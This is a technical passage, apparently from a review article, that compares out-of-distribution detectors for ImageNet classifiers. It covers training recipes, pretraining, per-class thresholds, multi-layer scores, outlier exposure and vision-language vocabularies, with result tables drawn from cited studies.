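| Novel image | 7 | 0.7 | 51 | 0.6 |

The known photograph's vector is much better aligned with the direction of its class, but the novel image is closer because its vector is shorter. When all vectors are scaled to length one, the known photograph is closer, as it should be.

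Differences in vector length between classes cause more trouble. If the vectors of one class average 10 in length and those of another average 20, and both vary by 10%, the second class is twice as spread out. The Mahalanobis score uses one covariance matrix for all classes, so it treats ordinary photographs of the second class as unusually far from their mean. False rejections could therefore concentrate in classes with long vectors. Rozumnyi and colleagues' figures cover only accepted novel images, so they can't be used to check this.

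Mahalanobis++ computes the class means and covariance from rescaled features. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, this lowers the FPR@95 by 18 points on DINOv3-7B and by 7 to 9 points on ResNet-50, SwinV2-B and both ConvNeXts. It makes almost no difference on ViT-B/16 and DINOv2-g, though the AUROC on ViT-B/16 falls slightly, from 81.4% to 80.3%.

The benefit of rescaling should depend on how much a network's feature lengths vary, which an engineer can measure using only images of known classes. It does not depend simply on whether the network is convolutional or a transformer. DINOv2-g and DINOv3-7B are both transformers that learned from unlabelled images, but rescaling hardly affects detection with one and greatly improves it with the other.

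### One architecture, 56 ways of training

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) separates the effect of training from that of architecture by keeping the architecture fixed. It compares 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet-1k but with different methods. The study ran 21 detectors on each network with eight sets of novel images, including SSB-hard, NINCO, handwritten digits, clothing pictures and the synthetic tests that accompany NINCO.

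Accuracy and AUROC were barely correlated across these 56 networks, although earlier studies had reported that more accurate classifiers make better detectors. The rank correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.38 among networks up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 (about 76%) and −0.08 among more accurate networks.

The table shows some of the results for individual training recipes from the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*. AUROC and FPR@95 are averages over all detectors and novel sets.

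| Training recipe | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.6% | 70.6% | 73.2% |
| Original | 76.2% | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% | 40.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% | 52.9% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% | 58.9% |
| A1 | 80.1% | 84.7% | 57.9% |
| A1h | 80.2% | 75.7% | 69.1% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% | 62.9% |

Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, worsens both accuracy and detection in its strongest forms. AugMix, which combines several distorted versions of one photograph, slightly improves both. MixUp blends two photographs and their labels, and CutMix pastes a piece of one photograph into another and mixes the labels. These two methods improve accuracy but worsen detection.

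The A1 and A1h networks are almost equally accurate, but their average AUROCs differ by nine points. A network's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well a detector will work on it, even when the architecture and training photographs are the same.

Krumpl and colleagues looked for a cause in the features of four networks. The features became more compressed from the original recipe through MixUp and CutMix to TorchVision 2, which includes both techniques. The largest logits also fell within a narrower range, so those of known and novel images overlapped more. This is consistent with training on mixed labels. If a picture is half dog and half cat and labeled 50% for each, training penalizes the network for giving one class a very high logit. Training therefore does less to encourage the strong responses to known objects that MSP and the energy score rely on.

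Some detectors' performance dropped more than others'. ASH, SCALE and ReAct did best or nearly best with the original training recipe, which researchers usually use to develop detectors. SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 networks, but its results varied widely. GRAM, which uses correlations among features in several layers, had an average AUROC only 1.7 points lower than on the original network.

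Krumpl and colleagues divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. The type of novel image accounted for 34%, the network alone for 10% and the detector alone for 7%. The particular combination of network and detector accounted for 21%, more than the two accounted for separately. When they left out the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors struggle, the combination's share rose to about a third.

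These results may somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because the researchers tuned each detector's settings on separate validation data that included novel images, which an engineer would not normally have.

### A ResNet-50 is not always the same ResNet-50

Comparisons across papers need to account for the training recipe. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with the A1 recipe, while the common benchmarks use the older weights. On the A1 network, the best of their 21 detectors accepts 31.4% of the iNaturalist plants. SCALE, one of those 21, accepts only 9.5% of the same collection on the older weights, according to Djurisic and colleagues.

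A detector can depend on one training recipe. ReAct, which caps large activations, nearly halved the energy score's error with the older weights, but on the A1 network it lowers the score's AUROC on Fi-ImageNet-1k from 71.5% to 54.5%, close to chance. Both networks have the same architecture and no negative features, so neither property explains the difference. If novel images don't produce abnormally large activations in the A1 network, the cap would remove information that helps separate them from known images, instead of removing misleadingly large activations.

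Some of the gap between ResNet-50 and stronger networks in Rozumnyi and colleagues' comparisons may come from the A1 training recipe. Their figure of 80.2% for ResNet-50 on Fi-ImageNet-1k may not hold for the older weights.

### Does training a network to use shape help?

The 56 networks also provide a test of the texture explanation, because they include the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted photographs to make it rely on shape.

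Detectors accept an average of 47.2% of novel images with the shape-trained network, slightly more than the 42.1% they accept with the original network. The shape-trained network is also much less accurate on ordinary photographs, at 60.2%, which may hide a benefit of shape training. With adversarially trained networks of similar accuracy, detectors accept about 65% of novel images, but those networks differ in other ways too. A network trained on both repainted and ordinary photographs avoids the loss of accuracy, reaching 76.7%, and detectors accept 44.8% of novel images with it.

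Another project trained three more networks in the collection, one to favour shape, one to favour texture, and one to use both.

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours shape | 76.3% | 88.3% | 44.7% |
| Favours texture | 75.3% | 89.0% | 41.5% |
| Uses both | 76.9% | 87.7% | 46.0% |

The network that favours texture has the lowest error of the three, the opposite of what the texture explanation predicts. The differences are small, and averaging over 21 detectors and eight different test sets could hide a benefit of shape training for particular images, such as novel objects with stripes. But a large general effect of texture bias on false acceptances should still have been visible. The averages don't show whether the shape-trained networks reject fewer smooth photographs of known classes.

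### Pretraining and the hardest novel images

Many of the strongest classifiers are pretrained on a larger dataset before training on the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues chose eight networks with different kinds of pretraining. The table gives each network's accuracy on the ReImageNet labels and the lowest FPR@95 among the 21 detectors on two sets.

| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy | Fi-ImageNet-1k | NINCO |
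|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 84.9% | 80.2% | 59.4% |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21k | 89.2% | 73.3% | 32.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 89.1% | 69.2% | 26.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 89.3% | 69.0% | 24.2% |
| DINOv2-g | 142 million unlabelled images | 89.1% | 68.7% | 29.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | Masked images, then ImageNet-21k | 90.3% | 67.8% | 17.0% |
| EVA02-L | Masked images, then ImageNet-21k | 91.5% | 65.0% | 16.9% |
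| DINOv3-7B | 1.7 billion unlabelled images | 90.1% | 64.4% | 18.1% |

In pretraining with masked images, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. The researchers left the two DINO networks unchanged and trained only a final layer to recognise the 1,000 classes.

From the weakest network to the strongest, the error falls by more than two thirds on NINCO but by only a fifth on Fi-ImageNet-1k. DINOv3-7B has about 260 times as many parameters as ResNet-50 and still accepts nearly two thirds of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images. Better networks evidently help much more with ordinary novel objects than with images that human checkers had mistaken for known classes.

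The eight networks differ in size and design as well as pretraining, so Rozumnyi and colleagues also compared seven pairs of networks, each pair with the same architecture. One network in each pair was trained only on ImageNet-1k, and the other was first trained on ImageNet-21k. Pretraining lowered the best FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k in every pair, by 4.7 points on average.

The gain varied considerably. The error fell from 79.7% to 69.0% for one ViT-B/16, but only from 78.6% to 77.1% for DeiT3-B, which has essentially the same architecture and a different training recipe. The effect of pretraining, like that of the choice of detector, seems to depend on the rest of the recipe.

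Two further pairs of networks had first learned to match images with text. Adding training on about 12,000 ImageNet classes before the final 1,000 lowered the error by 3.4 points on average and changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points. This fits Dietterich and Guyer's finding that extra training classes improve detection on small images.

The gain may also arise because ImageNet-21k contains many of the objects that benchmarks treat as novel, so a pretrained network may already have learned to recognise some of them. Such objects are novel only relative to the final list of 1,000 classes. The gain is legitimate for someone who wants to enforce that list, but it may overstate how well the network would handle something it had never encountered. The fur seals in NINCO also show that earlier training on a class does not guarantee detection.

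Across 30 classifiers, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that more accurate networks tended to have lower error, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Krumpl and colleagues found a near-zero correlation across 56 ResNet-50s. Differences in method may explain the different results. The 30 classifiers vary in architecture and pretraining data, and each gets its own best detector, whereas Krumpl and colleagues held architecture and data fixed and averaged over all detectors. More data or a better architecture may improve the features used for detection along with accuracy, but label mixing often raises accuracy without improving those features.

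### Do different networks reject the same known photographs?

If two networks each rejected 2,500 validation photographs independently of each other, they would have about 125 (5%) in common. If some photographs are inherently hard to recognise, the overlap should be much larger. None of the studies discussed here measures it.

Krumpl and colleagues provide indirect evidence by separating the photographs of known classes that a network classifies correctly from those it misclassifies. The table shows averages over the 56 networks.

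| Score | AUROC, correctly classified vs. novel | AUROC, misclassified vs. novel | AUROC, correctly classified vs. misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

MSP scores misclassified photographs much lower than correctly classified ones, which fits the earlier evidence about its rejections. GRAM scores the two groups similarly, so misclassified photographs should make up roughly the same share of its rejections as of all the photographs. The two detectors must therefore reject rather different sets of photographs on the same network.

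This pattern did not hold for the networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, on which all the detectors separated novel images from misclassified photographs about as well as from correctly classified ones. Switching to one of these training methods could therefore change the mix of photographs sent for checking, even if the detector and the 5% rejection rate stayed the same.

Accuracy also affects which photographs a detector can reject. EVA02-L misclassifies several thousand fewer validation photographs than ResNet-50 with the older weights, but the threshold rejects 5% for both networks. As a network improves, there are fewer misclassified photographs to reject, so more of the rejections may have to be clean photographs that it labels correctly. This could help explain why the rejected photographs in the Swin-B gallery look cleaner than those for ResNet-50, even if both networks treat plain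 images the same way.

Among these studies, only the LTS galleries give direct evidence on how the appearance of rejected photographs changes with architecture. They show just one selected row per network, so the plain backgrounds in the ViT-B/16 row may not reflect a real difference in behaviour.

A known peculiarity of vision transformers might link plain backgrounds to detection. These networks divide an image into patches and compute a vector, called a token, for each one. In some large vision transformers, a few of these vectors are much longer than the rest. They tend to come from uninformative background patches, and the network seems to use them to store information about the whole image.

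A photograph with a plain background has many such patches, so it might produce more of these long tokens or different ones. It is hard to predict whether that would raise or lower a detection score. The effect could also differ between architectures, because many ViT classifiers use a separate token that gathers information from all the patches, while Swin networks average the patch tokens. The smaller ViT-B/16 in the gallery may not produce the long tokens.

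Djurisic and colleagues did not examine individual tokens, so the connection remains a conjecture. One could test it by counting the long tokens in rejected and accepted photographs of the same class. A stronger test would compare two transformers that are identical except that one has extra "register" tokens, which give the network another place to store the information and largely remove the long background tokens. If the long background tokens cause the rejections, fewer plain photographs should fall below the threshold on the network with registers.

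## Can one error be reduced without increasing the other?

Both errors can fall together only if the scores of known and novel images become better separated. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Most remedies improve the separation for some kinds of novel image, but barely change it or make it worse for others.

### What moving the threshold does

For a score $s$ and threshold $\tau$, the two error rates are

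$$\text{false rejection} = P(s \le \tau \mid \text{known}), \qquad \text{false acceptance} = P(s > \tau \mid \text{novel}).$$

As $\tau$ rises, the first can only grow and the second can only shrink.

The earlier example of 10,000 photographs, 100 of them novel, shows how reducing one error increases the other. EVA02-L with Mahalanobis++ accepts 16.9% of NINCO images at the standard threshold. If known and novel scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, their averages must be 2.6 standard deviations apart, which implies an AUROC of 96.7%. Rozumnyi and colleagues report exactly that AUROC for this pairing, so the assumption is reasonable here. The table shows what would happen at other thresholds, and if a better score widened the gap to 3.1 standard deviations.

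| Known photographs accepted | Known photographs rejected, of 9,900 | Novel accepted, of 100 (gap 2.6) | Novel accepted, of 100 (gap 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 39 | 22 |
| 98% | 198 | 29 | 15 |
| 95% | 495 | 17 | 7 |
| 90% | 990 | 9 | 3 |

With the present score, cutting false rejections from 495 to 99 more than doubles the number of novel photographs accepted. If the operator switched to the better score and accepted 98% of known photographs, false rejections would fall from 495 to 198 and accepted novel photographs from 17 to 15. A lower FPR@95 can therefore allow fewer false rejections, but only if the operator lowers the threshold.

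The threshold also depends on a limited sample of images, so the real error rates may be worse than the measured ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) recomputed FPR@95 with a statistical guarantee that accounts for the limited sample. MSP's FPR@95 for near-OOD images rose from 55.25% to 57.69% on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

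### A threshold for each class

A single threshold that rejects 5% of known images overall may reject far more in some classes than in others. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) showed that the top logits of different classes cover different ranges in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It proposed a separate threshold for each predicted class, set to accept 95% of the known images that receive that prediction.

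These networks' false rejection rates varied widely between classes with a single threshold but were much closer to 5% with class-wise thresholds. A similar measurement on ImageNet would have to allow for chance. If every class had a true acceptance rate of 95% and about 50 test photographs, the lowest measured rate among 1,000 classes would still be roughly 82%, so a low rate in one class would not by itself show a real imbalance.

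When the false rejection rate varies between classes, the overall rate can change if a service receives a different mix of classes from the test set. Guarrera and colleagues simulated such changes on CIFAR-10 and found that the overall rate shifted by around one percentage point. They note that this can cause many extra false alarms, because known images usually make up most of the input. An attacker could also flood the system with images from a class that it often rejects.

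Class frequency in training can also cause imbalance. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) found that it affects which known classes a detector wrongly rejects and which classes the network assigns to novel images that the detector wrongly accepts. This probably matters less for ImageNet-1k, which has fairly similar numbers of photographs per class.

Class-wise thresholds can change the total number of errors, not just how they are distributed across classes. Subtracting each class's threshold from its scores gives a new score with a single threshold of zero, and this score may separate known from novel images better or worse than the original. For example, suppose that half of the known images belong to class A, with an average score of 15, and half to class B, with an average of 10. Novel images average 11 if the network assigns them to A and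 6 if it assigns them to B, and all scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A single threshold of 8.7 accepts about 95% of known images, but it also accepts nearly all novel images assigned to A and almost none assigned to B. Separate thresholds that accept 95% of the known images in each class accept only about 1% of the novel images assigned to either class.

But if the network assigns nearly all novel images to B, with an average score of 7, separate thresholds increase the share of novel images accepted from about 4% to 9%, because they lower the threshold for B. Guarrera and colleagues claim only that their scheme evens out the false alarms while keeping detection performance similar.

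Per-class thresholds are also hard to set accurately on ImageNet. With 50 validation photographs per class, the lowest-scoring 5% is two or three photographs, and a threshold based on so few would miss its target by about three percentage points in a typical class. An engineer could instead use the roughly 1,300 training photographs per class, but the network has already learned to fit those, so they probably score higher than new ones and would push the threshold up. The scheme also chooses the threshold by predicted class, so a beagle misclassified as a basset hound would have to pass the basset hound threshold. Equal rejection rates across predicted classes therefore do not guarantee equal rates across true classes.

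### Combining features with logits

A photograph of a dog whose breed is uncertain can have a low MSP but very typical features. A detector that used both MSP and feature typicality might accept it, and might also reject a novel image that gets a high MSP from unusual features.

Li and colleagues tested this idea with Hybrid-Add, which puts MSP and the Mahalanobis score on a common scale and adds them. Hybrid-Add beat both components on Textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate combination, did not consistently beat MSP and the Mahalanobis score either.

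ViM finds the main directions in which the training features vary and measures how much of a new image's feature vector lies outside them. It treats the size of this remainder as the logit of an extra class for novel images, and compares it with the ordinary logits. Krumpl and colleagues tested ViM on a ResNet-50, along with its two components, the energy score and the remainder, each separately. The table shows the AUROC of all three.

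| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 54.1% | 54.7% | 49.1% |
| Remainder alone | 55.3% | 69.8% | 94.4% |
| ViM | 57.9% | 72.2% | 95.0% |
| MSP | 68.3% | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 70.4% | 82.6% | 93.6% |

ViM beats both of the scores it combines on every set, so they complement each other. But it still does worse than MSP and the Mahalanobis score on SSB-hard and NINCO, because both of its component scores are weak there. This is partly due to the network's newer TorchVision weights, whose training recipe includes the label mixing that harms scores based on logits. With another network, EVA02-L, ViM had the lowest FPR@95 of 21 detectors on both iNaturalist and SSB-hard.

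Combining features with logits requires storing only statistics of the training features. But it cannot separate a fur seal from a sea lion if their penultimate features are nearly the same, because the logits are computed from those features too.

### Using several layers

A detector can also use the earlier layers, but the right weight for each layer is hard to choose. Krumpl and colleagues examined an older method that computes a Mahalanobis score at several layers and learns the weights from a sample of novel images. The best weights depended on which novel images were in the sample, and differed even between SSB-hard and NINCO. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the method's average AUROC was only 54.4%.

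Their own detector, PRISM, avoids learned weights. On ResNet-50 it takes the output of each of the four main stages, averages each over all positions and rescales each to length one, so that no layer dominates. It then joins the four vectors into one vector $z$. With the average $\mu$ of the training vectors and a matrix $W$ that holds the 512 directions in which those vectors vary most, it splits each image's vector into two parts:

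$$u = W^{\top}(z-\mu), \qquad r = (z-\mu) - W u.$$

The first part, $u$, describes the image in terms of familiar kinds of variation. The second, $r$, is what those directions cannot express. In symbols, the score described earlier is

$$s_{\text{PRISM}} = -\Big[\min_c\,(u-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(u-\mu_c)\Big]\cdot\lVert r\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma$ are the class means and shared covariance of $u$ in the training images. Suppose an ordinary known photograph has a distance of 500 and a squared remainder of 0.4, which gives a score of −200. A close-up of cloth with a distance of 700 and a squared remainder of 0.8 gets −560 and is easy to reject. A novel animal with values of 520 and 0.42 gets −218, which is close to the known photograph's score.

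The published results follow the same pattern. The table compares PRISM's FPR@95 with that of Mahalanobis++, which uses only the penultimate features.

| Novel set | ResNet-50, PRISM | ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ | Swin-T, PRISM | Swin-T, Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 82.7% | 69.5% | 78.9% | 70.5% |
| NINCO | 70.3% | 60.2% | 58.4% | 55.3% |
| iNaturalist | 36.3% | 48.8% | 22.8% | 11.2% |
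| OpenImage-O | 43.1% | 54.0% | 32.5% | 33.7% |
| Textures | 9.4% | 23.4% | 12.0% | 35.8% |

PRISM greatly reduces false acceptances on Textures but accepts more of the novel images that resemble known classes. The early layers respond to edges and surface patterns, which help to recognise a close-up of cloth but not to tell one seal from another. PRISM's average in the study is better partly because it also accepts almost no handwritten digits or pictures of clothing on either network.

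Most of its success on ImageNet comes from the distance. The distance alone has an average FPR@95 of 38.6%, compared with 58.2% for the remainder alone and 35.8% for the product. The extra computing time is under 1% when the network processes at least 16 images at once.

PRISM could increase errors on known images. A blurred or very smooth photograph of a mug may produce unusual features in the early layers even if the last layer easily classifies it as a mug, and PRISM would then score it as more likely to be novel. Krumpl and colleagues did not test known images of this kind.

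### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure changes the classifier itself, so it is no longer a post-hoc method. During training, the network sees ordinary labelled images along with outliers that belong to none of its classes, and learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes for every outlier. The loss that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\big[\ell(f(x'), y_u)\big],$$

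where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $y$ is the correct label, $y_u$ gives every class the same probability and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. With ten classes, the ideal MSP for an outlier is 0.1. The method targets false acceptances, and it works to the extent that later novel images resemble the outliers.

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without this extra term, three times each. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the novel sets, which included CIFAR-100, house numbers, textures and scenes. It did not help with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, probably because these digits look so different from the natural photographs used as outliers.

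The networks also classified known images less accurately, both on ordinary test images and on shifted ones, where accuracy fell by over 10%. The shifted images included corrupted pictures and pictures of the same classes from other collections. The experiment used CIFAR-10 and a small network, so the loss on ImageNet could be larger or smaller.

Accuracy does not determine how many shifted images a detector would reject, and Li and colleagues did not report that number. But a network that has learned to give low confidence on a wide range of inputs will probably also give lower confidence on unusual pictures of known classes, so MSP would reject more of them. A benchmark that sets its threshold on ordinary test images would record the improvement but not these extra rejections.

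Giving the network an explicit "none of these" class has a similar weakness. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it could not reliably do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

### Naming things outside the known classes

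With a vision-language model, a detector can also describe what is novel in words. A model such as CLIP learns from captioned images to map images and phrases into the same vector space, so that a photograph of a cat lies close to "a photo of a cat". It can classify images by comparing them with the names of the 1,000 classes, without any training on ImageNet. A detector can add the names of other things and check whether an image matches one of them better than it matches any class name.

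NegLabel, the method that Rozumnyi and colleagues used, first turns the cosine similarity between an image vector $h$ and a name vector $t$ into a positive number, $e^{h^{\top}t/0.01}$. The score is the share of the total that belongs to the known names:

$$s_{\text{NegLabel}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{known names}} e^{h^{\top}t/0.01}}{\sum_{\text{known names}} e^{h^{\top}t/0.01} + \sum_{\text{outside names}} e^{h^{\top}t/0.01}}.$$

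Suppose a photograph of a fur seal has a similarity of 0.30 to "sea lion" and 0.32 to "fur seal", and that all other names are negligible. If "fur seal" is among the outside names, the score is $1/(1+e^{2}) \approx 0.12$ and the detector rejects the image. If the outside names are instead 5,000 unrelated words with a similarity of 0.18 each, the same network gives the same photograph a score of 0.97 and the detector accepts it.

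Rozumnyi and colleagues compared four vocabularies on eight vision-language models. The first consisted of 5,000 names from WordNet, chosen to be as unlike the known classes as possible. For the second, they asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each known class, which gave about 19,600 names after they removed duplicates and known classes. The third combined both lists, and the fourth used the true names of the novel objects in each test set. The table shows the mean FPR@95. A dash means the images have no usable names.

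| Novel set | WordNet names | Generated relatives | Both lists | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 13.8% |
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 17.0% |
| Textures | 66.4% | 72.4% | 67.9% | 7.5% |
| Places | 47.7% | 73.4% | 63.1% | – |
| iNaturalist | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% | – |

On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best scores without outside names accepted 77.8% on average, so unrelated WordNet names helped only slightly. The generated relatives helped much more because many objects in this set are relatives of known classes. The WordNet names worked better for plants and scenes.

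Changing only the names caused the drop from 58.6% to 13.8%. The image vectors must therefore already contain most of the information needed to separate these novel objects from the known classes, and the detector fails mainly because its vocabulary lacks the right words. This conclusion applies to models trained on images with text, and the features of a ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 classes may not contain the same information.

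Nobody could deploy the detector with true names, because its vocabulary comes from the labels of the test images, and an operator would not know in advance which novel objects will appear. Its result estimates how much the error could fall with a better vocabulary. The detector also has the advantage of using only 522 outside names, all of them relevant. A practical list needs thousands, and some may match photographs of known classes by accident.

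The iNaturalist results show that extra names can make a detector reject more known images. Adding a name enlarges the denominator, so it can only lower an image's score. Adding the generated relatives to the WordNet names must therefore have lowered every plant photograph's score, yet the share accepted rose from 1.2% to 5.2%. This is possible only if the threshold also fell, which means the scores of the lowest-scoring known photographs fell even more. At the old threshold, the detector would have rejected more than 5% of known photographs with the longer list.

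Adding the name "fur seal" helps a detector reject fur seals, but it can also lower the score of a sea lion photographed from an odd angle. If the photo's similarity is 0.31 to both "sea lion" and "fur seal", its score is 0.50, whereas it would be close to 1 without "fur seal".

Compared with supervised classifiers, these vision-language models do better on the hardest images and worse on more ordinary ones. With both lists, they accept an average of 58.8% of Fi-ImageNet-1k and 40.7% of NINCO. The eight supervised networks average 69.7% and 27.9%, using the best detector for each network and dataset. The vision-language models are also less accurate classifiers as a group, with accuracies of 73.5% to 88.6%, compared with 84.9% to 91.5% for the supervised networks. An engineer could keep a supervised classifier and use a vision-language model only for detection, but this would require running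 a second network.

In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that VLM-based detectors coped well with common image noise but were highly sensitive to how the class names were phrased. Rozumnyi and colleagues found a related problem with EOE, a method that prompts a language model for likely novel categories. When they repeated the same request, EOE's FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k averaged 70.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Results with the lists of close relatives varied less, by 1.0 to 1.5 points.

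### What happens to unusual known photographs

None of these studies reports how a remedy affects plain photographs of known classes. Li and colleagues come closest to addressing atypical images. They tested existing scores, rather than a remedy, on photographs with several valid labels, and they measured accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images. Lee and colleagues tested noisy images, which are unusual in a different way from a clean mug on a white table. Guarrera and colleagues measured acceptance by class, so their results could single out a class of mostly plain objects but not a plain photograph in a varied class.

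The other comparisons use FPR@95 or AUROC. A remedy could halve the FPR@95 while shifting false rejections from cluttered photographs to plain ones, and the published figures would show only the lower FPR@95.

### Is the supervised approach beyond repair?

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment can fix detectors built on supervised classifiers, because these detectors measure whether an image has unusual features or an uncertain label, and neither is the same as belonging to a new class.

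Part of their argument applies to any detector that learns only from known images. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image $x$ is novel are

$$\frac{P(\text{novel}\mid x)}{P(\text{known}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{novel})}{p(x\mid \text{known})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{novel})}{P(\text{known})}.$$

A detector can learn about $p(x\mid\text{known})$ from images of known classes, but $p(x\mid\text{novel})$ depends on which other images it will receive. Outliers and names from outside the known classes help by supplying a guess about $p(x\mid\text{novel})$, and both fail when that guess is wrong.

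An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that modeling known images more accurately is not enough to improve detection. The Mahalanobis score is in effect a statistical model of the training features. When they deliberately made that model fit ResNet-50's features less well, by blending the covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike, it got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images.

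They raise a similar objection to ensembles and Bayesian methods, which measure the uncertainty that comes from a network's limited training data. This uncertainty shrinks as the network sees more images of known classes, but seeing them doesn't make novel objects any less likely to appear.

The practical gains are nevertheless large. Averaged over 14 novel sets other than Fi-ImageNet-1k, the lowest FPR@95 that Rozumnyi and colleagues found was 57.1% for ResNet-50 and 21.2% for EVA02-L. On NINCO, the lowest rates were 59.4% and 16.9%. An operator could use such a gain to reduce either error. If the operator of EVA02-L tolerated ResNet-50's 59.4% on NINCO, the false rejection rate would fall from 5% to about 0.2% under the normal model used above. The real figure is probably higher, because mislabelled and cluttered photographs give the known scores a longer tail than a normal distribution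 has, but there is clearly room to lower both errors at once.

Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining helps, but they caution that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k have already seen the supposedly novel classes of ImageNet-OOD. This prior exposure seems to affect the results reported by Rozumnyi and colleagues. EVA02-L, which was trained on ImageNet-21k labels, and DINOv3-7B, which learned from unlabelled images, have similar error rates on NINCO (16.9% and 18.1%). On ImageNet-OOD, DINOv3-7B's error rate is 38.4%, about twice EVA02-L's 18.8%.

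The claim that supervised detectors are misspecified is right in that training on known classes does not guarantee recognising new ones, but such detectors can still improve. Richer features have separated most ordinary novel objects from known ones. Novel classes closely related to known ones remain hard to detect, and the experiment with true names suggests that detecting them requires some information about what else the image might show.
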